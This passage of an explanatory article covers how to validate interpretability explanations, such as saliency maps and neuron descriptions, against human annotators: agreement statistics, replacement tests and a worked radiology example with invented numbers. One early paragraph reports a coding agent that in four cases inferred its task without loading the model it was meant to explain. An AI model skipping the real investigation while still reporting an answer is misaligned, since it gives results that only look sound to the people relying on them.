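| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not tested |

Always choosing the most common category would be right for 44 per cent of components, so the category scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions are a harder test. In the program about the letter "x", one head averages information equally over all earlier positions. The agent correctly wrote that the head calculates the running share, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the "x" positions. A human expert might well find that description plausible, and only checking it against the known program shows that it is wrong.

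Gemini had the best descriptions for the small models but by far the worst for Llama, where it often labeled signals that only accompany the answer as causes of it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal suggests that results from purpose-built circuits may not hold for ordinary models.

Khan and colleagues also provide evidence that a system can reach the right answer without investigating soundly. They gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which used the same Claude model as HyVE but not its fixed steps. The two systems identified the task equally often (0.767), but Claude Code tested its explanation by intervention in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model it was supposed to explain.

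### Three people, one neuron

The largest collection with several human descriptions of each component comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). It covers about 20,000 neurons from seven image models. For each neuron, three crowdworkers independently described what was common to the image regions that activated it most.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) used these descriptions to test their method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. They kept 103 neurons for which at least two of the three descriptions were fairly similar. Even for these neurons, people's descriptions of the same neuron had an average similarity of only 0.788 on one measure. The method's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.777 to the people's, and labelling every neuron "depictions" scored 0.786. On another measure, "depictions" scored 0.250, about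 twice the similarity between the people's descriptions (0.122).

The floor is therefore about as high as the human benchmark, or higher, so the scores are almost useless for judging whether a description is right. Bai and colleagues attribute this to noisy annotations. The similarity measures probably contribute too, because a vague word can be moderately close to many different descriptions, much as a hedged region overlaps with several outlines.

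### Rating descriptions instead of writing them

People often agree more when they judge a finished description. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated descriptions of 40 sparse autoencoder features. They agreed 92.5 per cent of the time on whether a description was plausible (kappa 0.83), but 70 per cent of the time (kappa 0.58) when choosing among three labels for how a feature's inputs relate to its effects.

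Two annotators in Khan and colleagues' study also reached a kappa of 0.83 when rating the quality of 68 descriptions, but they were given each component's correct role. We can't infer that they would have agreed on what a component did without this answer key. Their kappa was only 0.37 for whether a proposed experiment would properly test a hypothesis, a question with no answer key.

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated explanations on seven qualities, including faithfulness and usefulness. For one of the two systems they rated, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.02, which means almost no agreement beyond chance. The paper attributes this to differences in strictness between evaluators with different expertise, and points out that 78 per cent of the ratings were within one point of each other. But two people choosing at random among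 three neighbouring grades would also be within one point 78 per cent of the time. They would agree exactly 33 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent in the study. The ratings could therefore reflect different standards, explanations of very similar quality or guesswork.

Even close agreement among raters can be misleading if they see the wrong examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers usually show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Suppose a neuron responds only to spaniels but is described as "dogs". Every image the raters see shows a dog, so they all approve the description, although most dogs do not activate the neuron.

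Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead asked crowdworkers which images in a wider sample contained the described concept, then correlated the answers with the neuron's activations. The crowdworkers were wrong 13 per cent of the time even for clear concepts such as lizards. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a crowdworker with that error rate would mark about 9 of them and 129 of the others. Only 6 per cent of the marked images would show a lizard, or 31 per cent of those that two people independently marked.

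The researchers therefore combined two ratings per image with a prior probability, using Bayes' rule as STAPLE does. The prior was either 1 per cent for every image or an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. For one image model, Bai and colleagues' method came second out of five with the uniform prior and third with SigLIP's. Another method, Linear Explanations, came first with both. Its lead was smaller with the uniform prior, which may be the fairer comparison because Linear Explanations learns from SigLIP.

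### Can a model replace the human raters?

Many researchers now use language models as raters, after checking them against a few people. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a model labelled 150 examples, and the model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. This is the right comparison, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with 150 examples. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used a formal test of whether a model can replace an annotator, with three graduate students and 100 features. The model passed, but the test included an allowance of 0.15, so the model did not have to be quite as good as a student.

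Other checks are weaker. *C²R* (2026) reports that a model matched three annotators on 97.3 per cent of predictions about when features would be active. Features are usually inactive, so the high match rate may be partly due to chance, and the correlation between the human and model scores was a less striking 0.74. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people and GPT-4o put nearly the same share of 100 features in each interpretability category. They could have done so while disagreeing about which features belonged in each category, though most of their scores for individual features were also close.

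A model judge can match people on the same examples and still give unstable scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied scores that depend on how well a language model can use a feature's description to recognise when the feature is active. When they drew a new random set of example texts, the intraclass correlation between a feature's old and new scores was at most 0.35, and in several cases about zero. On three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Human ratings of a single draw would not reveal this problem.

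### Checking a disputed label

Researchers who disagree about what an attention head does can change its output, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes as the proposed label implies. They can also repeat the test on thousands of inputs. This kind of test isn't available to radiologists who disagree about whether a faint haze is fluid, because they cannot remove the haze and see what changes in the patient.

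Researchers can also test descriptions of features by changing the input. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to concepts that people had marked in images, then created pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature represents red wings, it should respond when only the colour of the wings changes.

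Such tests remove some of the ambiguity, but researchers still need conventions for naming parts. Experiments can show that head 2.6 attends most to the previous token in 42 per cent of passages, but researchers have to choose what percentage qualifies a head as a "previous-token head". Two teams could therefore agree on every measurement and still give the head different names.

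## How should a validation study be designed and its result worded?

It helps to write the final claim before collecting annotations, because different claims need different studies. Researchers who only want to report that a saliency map overlaps with radiologists' outlines need one set of outlines. Those who want to say that the map agrees with radiologists as closely as another radiologist would need outlines from several radiologists, and they must not score any radiologist against a reference that includes that person's own outlines. A claim about the map's faithfulness to the model needs experiments on the model, which additional outlines cannot replace.

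### Instructions and recruitment

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the annotation procedure affects which words people mark. They used 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 commonsense questions. Three workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the important words in each text after seeing the correct answer.

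The site's own quality ratings did not reliably identify careful workers. Among workers with an approval rate above 80 per cent, about 17 per cent of the annotations of the commonsense questions marked no words, although the instructions said that such work would be rejected. The share fell to 1.7 per cent among workers with an approval rate above 95 per cent, but some of them still marked only the first word or chose words at random. Chiang and Lee therefore ran trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand before comparing instructions.

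The table shows three of their seven instructions for the film reviews. The last two columns give the kappa between an explanation method and whichever of the three workers it matched best.

| Instruction | Share of words marked | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each word that supports the sentiment | 36% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark each word whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
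| Extract the supporting parts (with examples that highlight whole phrases) | 45% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Integrated Gradients ranked first of five methods under the removal instruction and third under the other two. A researcher could therefore change which method ranks first by rewording one sentence of the instructions. The differences come from only 100 sentences and have no confidence intervals, so some may be due to chance. Integrated Gradients also did not rank first on the commonsense questions under any of the three instructions.

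Workers annotating the film reviews agreed most when given the removal instruction, probably because it gave them a test to apply to each word. Adding example annotations to a vague instruction changed how much workers marked but did not make them agree more.

In radiology, "outline the fluid" and "outline whatever you would need to see to make this diagnosis" are different tasks. The second is closer to what an explanation should show, since it lets a radiologist include a displaced windpipe. Either can be reasonable, but readers need the exact wording to interpret the score, and papers often omit it. For the seven datasets in ERASER, Chiang and Lee found detailed instructions or a description of the annotators' qualifications, but never both.

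### What annotators should see and record

If readers know the finding in advance, as in CheXlocalize, the study measures only whether they agree on the evidence for it. To learn whether they would also have found it themselves, researchers can first ask for a diagnosis and its evidence, then reveal the label and ask for the evidence again where the diagnosis differs from the label. The diagnosis has to come first because readers can't forget the label once they have seen it.

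Readers should not see the saliency map before they mark the image. If a bright patch draws their attention to a spot, their outlines are no longer independent of the explanation being validated.

Asking annotators how confident they are takes little extra time. An annotator can draw one line around the area that is definitely evidence and another around the area that might be. Researchers can then leave the uncertain zone out of the score, or check whether annotators disagree mainly there. If two annotators disagree about an area and both are fully confident, they probably follow different conventions, and a clearer rule may help.

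Having each reader annotate some of the images again shows how much of the disagreement would remain if one person did all the annotation. The gap between readings has to be long enough for readers to forget the images, and the repeats should be mixed with new images. Twenty repeated images per reader are enough for a rough estimate.

### More images or more readers?

Researchers with a fixed budget have to choose between annotating more images and collecting more outlines per image, because an outline costs the same either way. Published recommendations range from one annotation per case to more than 100.

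*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated tests of two models against human ratings. The researchers built on a simulator from *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) and fitted it to real collections of offensive and toxic posts. One simulated model gave responses from the same distribution as the people, and the other gave slightly distorted ones. The researchers counted how often a significance test detected the difference.

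For scores based on the size of the error, fewer items with more responses each worked better, up to about 100 responses per item. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 responses per item to detect the difference in average error. But when the score was the share of items on which one model came closer to the average human response, adding items helped more than adding responses per item.

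*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with plain categories, found that 1,000 annotations or fewer could be enough for every dataset, given a suitable score. The best number per item again depended on the score. For posts rated for offensiveness, accuracy against the most common answer needed 2,500 annotations and worked best with two per item. A score that compared the shares of all the answers needed only 1,000, with 140 per item.

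That second design has only about seven items. It may detect a difference in a simulation where all items come from one known distribution, but few radiologists would accept seven X-rays as representative of their patients. In the same simulations, the confidence intervals for that score were narrowest with about seven annotations per item, not 140.

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, reached the opposite conclusion for a narrower question. They proved that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per case is the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers. For example, labelling three times as many cases helps more than taking a majority vote of three labels per case, for the same money. The majority vote can raise the expected difference between the classifiers' scores by a factor of at most 1.5, while the extra cases reduce the random error by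 a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The result can fail if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier or if unlabelled cases are expensive.

These results are compatible because they answer different questions. One label per case is enough to estimate which method agrees more often with a typical annotator, but describing how opinion divides on each case takes many more labels. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar pattern in training. About 10 annotators per item were enough for models to learn what share of people give each answer, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about.

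The figures from the simulations don't transfer directly to radiologists. If each outline takes two minutes, 25 outlines on each of 1,000 X-rays would take 833 hours. The simulated models gave as many responses per item as the people did, so extra responses made the models' averages more stable too. A saliency method normally produces only one map per image, so there is no average to stabilize. Homan and colleagues treated every response as independent, which is reasonable if each person rates only one post. But when the same five radiologists outline every image, a radiologist's habit, such as drawing wide margins, affects the whole study, and adding images won't average it out.

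The total number of readers matters separately from the number per image. Five radiologists who each outline the same 100 images produce 500 outlines, five per image. Ten radiologists who each outline 50 of those images also produce 500 outlines, five per image, but each person's habits have half as much influence. For most studies with scarce experts, three to five readers per image, drawn from as large a group as possible, is a sensible compromise. If the images are expensive, for example because each needs a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, more readers per image make better use of them.

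### Comparing the explanation with a left-out reader

CheXlocalize used separate panels for the reference and the human benchmark, which is simple but leaves fewer readers for each. Alternatively, researchers can leave out one reader at a time, score both that reader and the explanation against the remaining readers, and average the results.

*Williams' index* summarises such a comparison in one number:

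W = (average agreement between the explanation and each reader) / (average agreement between pairs of readers)

The index works with any measure of agreement, such as Dice or kappa. A value of 1 means the explanation agrees with the readers as well as they agree with one another. *Two methods for validating brain tissue classifiers* (Martin-Fernandez, Bouix and colleagues, 2005) used the index to compare seven programs on brain scans of 40 people without first merging the results into a reference.

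Because the index is a ratio, it can be high even when much of the agreement does not depend on the individual patient. For the enlarged hearts in the earlier example, an outline from the wrong patient would score 0.88 (an IoU of 0.75 divided by the readers' 0.85).

Radiologists have a related test for new imaging methods, which the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski developed. It compares how often two radiologists agree when both use the old method with how often they agree when one of them uses the new method. For an explanation, the corresponding quantity is

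γ = (agreement between two readers) − (agreement between the explanation and a reader)

Before the study, the researchers choose the largest shortfall they would accept, such as 0.05. They call the explanation interchangeable with a reader only if the whole confidence interval for γ lies below that limit. This is stricter than requiring only that the study find no significant difference, because a study that is too small can miss a real one.

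### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 cases are usually enough. Any measure of similarity between two annotations can be used, so researchers could apply it to outlines as follows:

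1. Leave out reader j. For each image, calculate the explanation's average Dice with the remaining readers, and reader j's average Dice with the same readers.
2. Let p be the share of images on which the explanation does at least as well as reader j, and q the share on which reader j does at least as well as the explanation.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether p > q − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model.
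4. Repeat this for every reader, with a correction for multiple tests. The explanation passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The value is highest for experts because replacing them saves the most money. That reason doesn't apply to judging an explanation, since a saliency map doesn't save a radiologist's fee, so an ε of zero is easier to defend. With an ε of 0.2 and no ties, the true value of p only has to exceed 0.40, so an explanation could pass despite being worse than the reader on more than half of the images.

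The test also counts wins without measuring how large each win or loss is. Suppose the readers' average Dice is 0.70 on every image, and a map scores 0.75 on 60 images but misses the lesion completely on the other 40. The map wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and could pass, although its Williams' index is only 0.64.

Test results can also be misleading when most of the answers are the same. In one collection of summary ratings, the model with the best average win rate against people had a correlation of only 0.12 with their ratings. On one question, people gave the top score 89 per cent of the time, and the model gave it about as often. A fixed box that finds every enlarged heart has the same problem, so the test needs to be run on a simple baseline too.

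When different readers mark different images, leaving out one reader at a time becomes difficult. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid the problem by drawing three human annotations for each case and replacing one of them, at random, with the model's. The model passes if, in at least 95 per cent of resamples,

R(mixed) > R(human) − 0.1 × (1 − R(human))

where R is the agreement within the three annotations, usually Krippendorff's alpha. If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the mixed group may fall to 0.56.

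In simulations with known answers, the new test accepted 88 per cent of the models that were better than the annotators when it used 100 cases, and 98 per cent when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5 per cent of the worse ones. It made better decisions than the 2025 test where both could be used. But the allowance grows as annotators agree less, and a model that answered at random began to pass when their agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They tested it only on categories and grades, so its error rates for outlines are unknown.

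### Why a ratio above 1 is not superhuman

An explanation can have a Williams' index above 1 just by being typical, like the model in Richie and colleagues' simulation. For categories, Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that repeats the annotators' majority answer does at least as well as every annotator on every case in their test.

A shared bias has a similar effect. In the earlier example of two readers who both draw a circular lesion too large, a map with a radius halfway between theirs would have an index of 1.12, while a map that marked the lesion exactly would have an index of 0.91.

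The index is even less reliable when readers split into two groups. In the earlier example, where five experts split three to two, their average Dice with one another is only 0.40, so the map that highlights both regions has an index of 1.67.

To show that an explanation locates disease better than radiologists do, researchers need a standard, such as a CT scan taken on the same day, that doesn't come from radiologists reading the same images.

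### Resampling images and readers

A confidence interval should reflect how much the result would vary with new patients and new readers. The usual bootstrap resamples only the images, so its interval leaves out the variation that would come from replacing the study's five readers with others.

Homan and colleagues resample the items and then, separately for each item, the responses. This suits a crowd in which each person rates one or two posts. When the same few expert readers mark every image, resampling images and readers independently is better. This method, called the *pigeonhole bootstrap*, uses each selected reader's scores on the selected images. If reader 5 is drawn twice, that reader's habits count twice on every image. The calculation has to leave out comparisons between two copies of the same reader, because they would agree perfectly.

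The bootstrap understates variance in small samples, so with only five readers this interval still understates the uncertainty that comes from readers by about 10 per cent. Each reader's scores are therefore worth publishing as well.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A team has a network that detects pleural effusions and wants to compare two saliency methods, X and Y. Everything below is invented.

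The team chooses 100 X-rays that show an effusion and that the network classified correctly, so the study will not cover explanations of the network's mistakes. Five radiologists outline the fluid, knowing that it is present but without seeing the maps. They follow a written rule to leave out any part that overlaps the heart. The team sets each method's cut-off on separate images. Two months later, each radiologist outlines 20 of the images again.

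As a lower bound for comparison, the team uses a fixed region, the area that the radiologists marked most often in other patients. The table shows the average Dice score against each reader's outlines.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other four readers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Method X | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
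| Method Y | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Fixed region | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The human benchmark is a Dice of 0.70 between outlines by different readers. Two outlines by the same reader have an average Dice of 0.82, so about 60 per cent of the disagreement (0.18 out of 0.30) would remain even if one person drew every outline.

If the readers have no shared bias, a Dice of 0.70 between them suggests a ceiling between 0.79 and 0.85. The team also merges the outlines from each set of four readers, keeping whatever at least two of them marked, and scores the result against the fifth reader's outline. The average is 0.76, so the ceiling can't be much lower than that. Method X's score is 51 to 57 per cent of the way from floor to ceiling, and a typical reader's is 73 to 82 per cent.

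Williams' index is 0.83 for X and 0.79 for Y. The readers' indices, each calculated against the other four, range from 0.90 to 1.04, so an ordinary reader can score above 1. In the alternative annotator test, X does at least as well as the left-out reader on 25 to 33 per cent of the images, depending on which reader is left out. X fails against all five readers, even with an ε of 0.2.

The team then calculates 95 per cent intervals in two ways.

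| Difference in average Dice | Estimate | Resampling images only | Resampling images and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X minus fixed region | 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Readers minus method X | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Method X minus method Y | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

Method X is clearly better than the fixed region and clearly worse than another reader. Its lead over Y looks significant when the team resamples only the images, but not when it resamples the readers too. This is because reader 5 draws wide outlines that suit X's broad maps. About a third of the resamples leave this reader out, and X's lead then shrinks to about 0.005.

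The readers contribute about twice as much variance as the images to the estimated gap between the readers and X. Doubling the number of readers would narrow the interval around that gap by roughly 18 per cent, compared with roughly 9 per cent for doubling the number of images.

Next, the team splits the images by how well the readers agreed.

| Images | Readers | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
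| 50 with the closest agreement | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 50 with the least agreement | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The two methods are equally good where the readers agree, and all of X's lead comes from the disputed images. (Sorting images by the same agreement that the table reports exaggerates the difference between 0.80 and 0.60. Sorting them by the readers' confidence would avoid this.)

Y leads X by 0.64 to 0.62 against a majority vote of the five readers, but X leads Y by 0.66 to 0.54 against the union of their annotations. Because the ranking depends on the reference, the team should not claim that either method agrees better with radiologists.

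At this point, the team would do better to ask all five readers how wide a margin they meant to draw, add a rule about margin width, and test the rule on new images. Dropping reader 5 after seeing the results would let the team choose the outcome.

### What the results allow the team to write

The word "validated" would hide most of these findings. The table lists more precise claims, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each needs.

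| Wording | Evidence needed | Can the team use it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The regions from method X overlapped with five radiologists' outlines (average Dice 0.58)." | The scores, the instructions and the cut-off | Yes |
| "Method X responded to the individual image, and not only to where effusions usually are." | A floor, and an interval for the difference that excludes zero | Yes |
| "Method X agreed with radiologists less closely than they agreed with one another (difference 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.19)." | Benchmark readers outside the reference, and resampling of both images and readers | Yes |
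| "Method X agreed with radiologists better than method Y did." | An interval that excludes zero, and the same ranking with other reasonable references | No |
| "Method X agreed with radiologists about as well as another radiologist would." | A limit chosen in advance, and a shortfall whose whole interval lies below it | No |
| "Method X located the fluid more accurately than radiologists did." | An independent standard, such as CT | No |
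| "The network relied on the regions that method X highlighted." | Tests in which covering or editing those regions changes the prediction more than changing other regions of the same size | No |
| "Method X is faithful for this network and this kind of image." | Several such tests, including planted shortcuts that the network has learned to use, and a check that the maps change when the network's weights are randomised | No |
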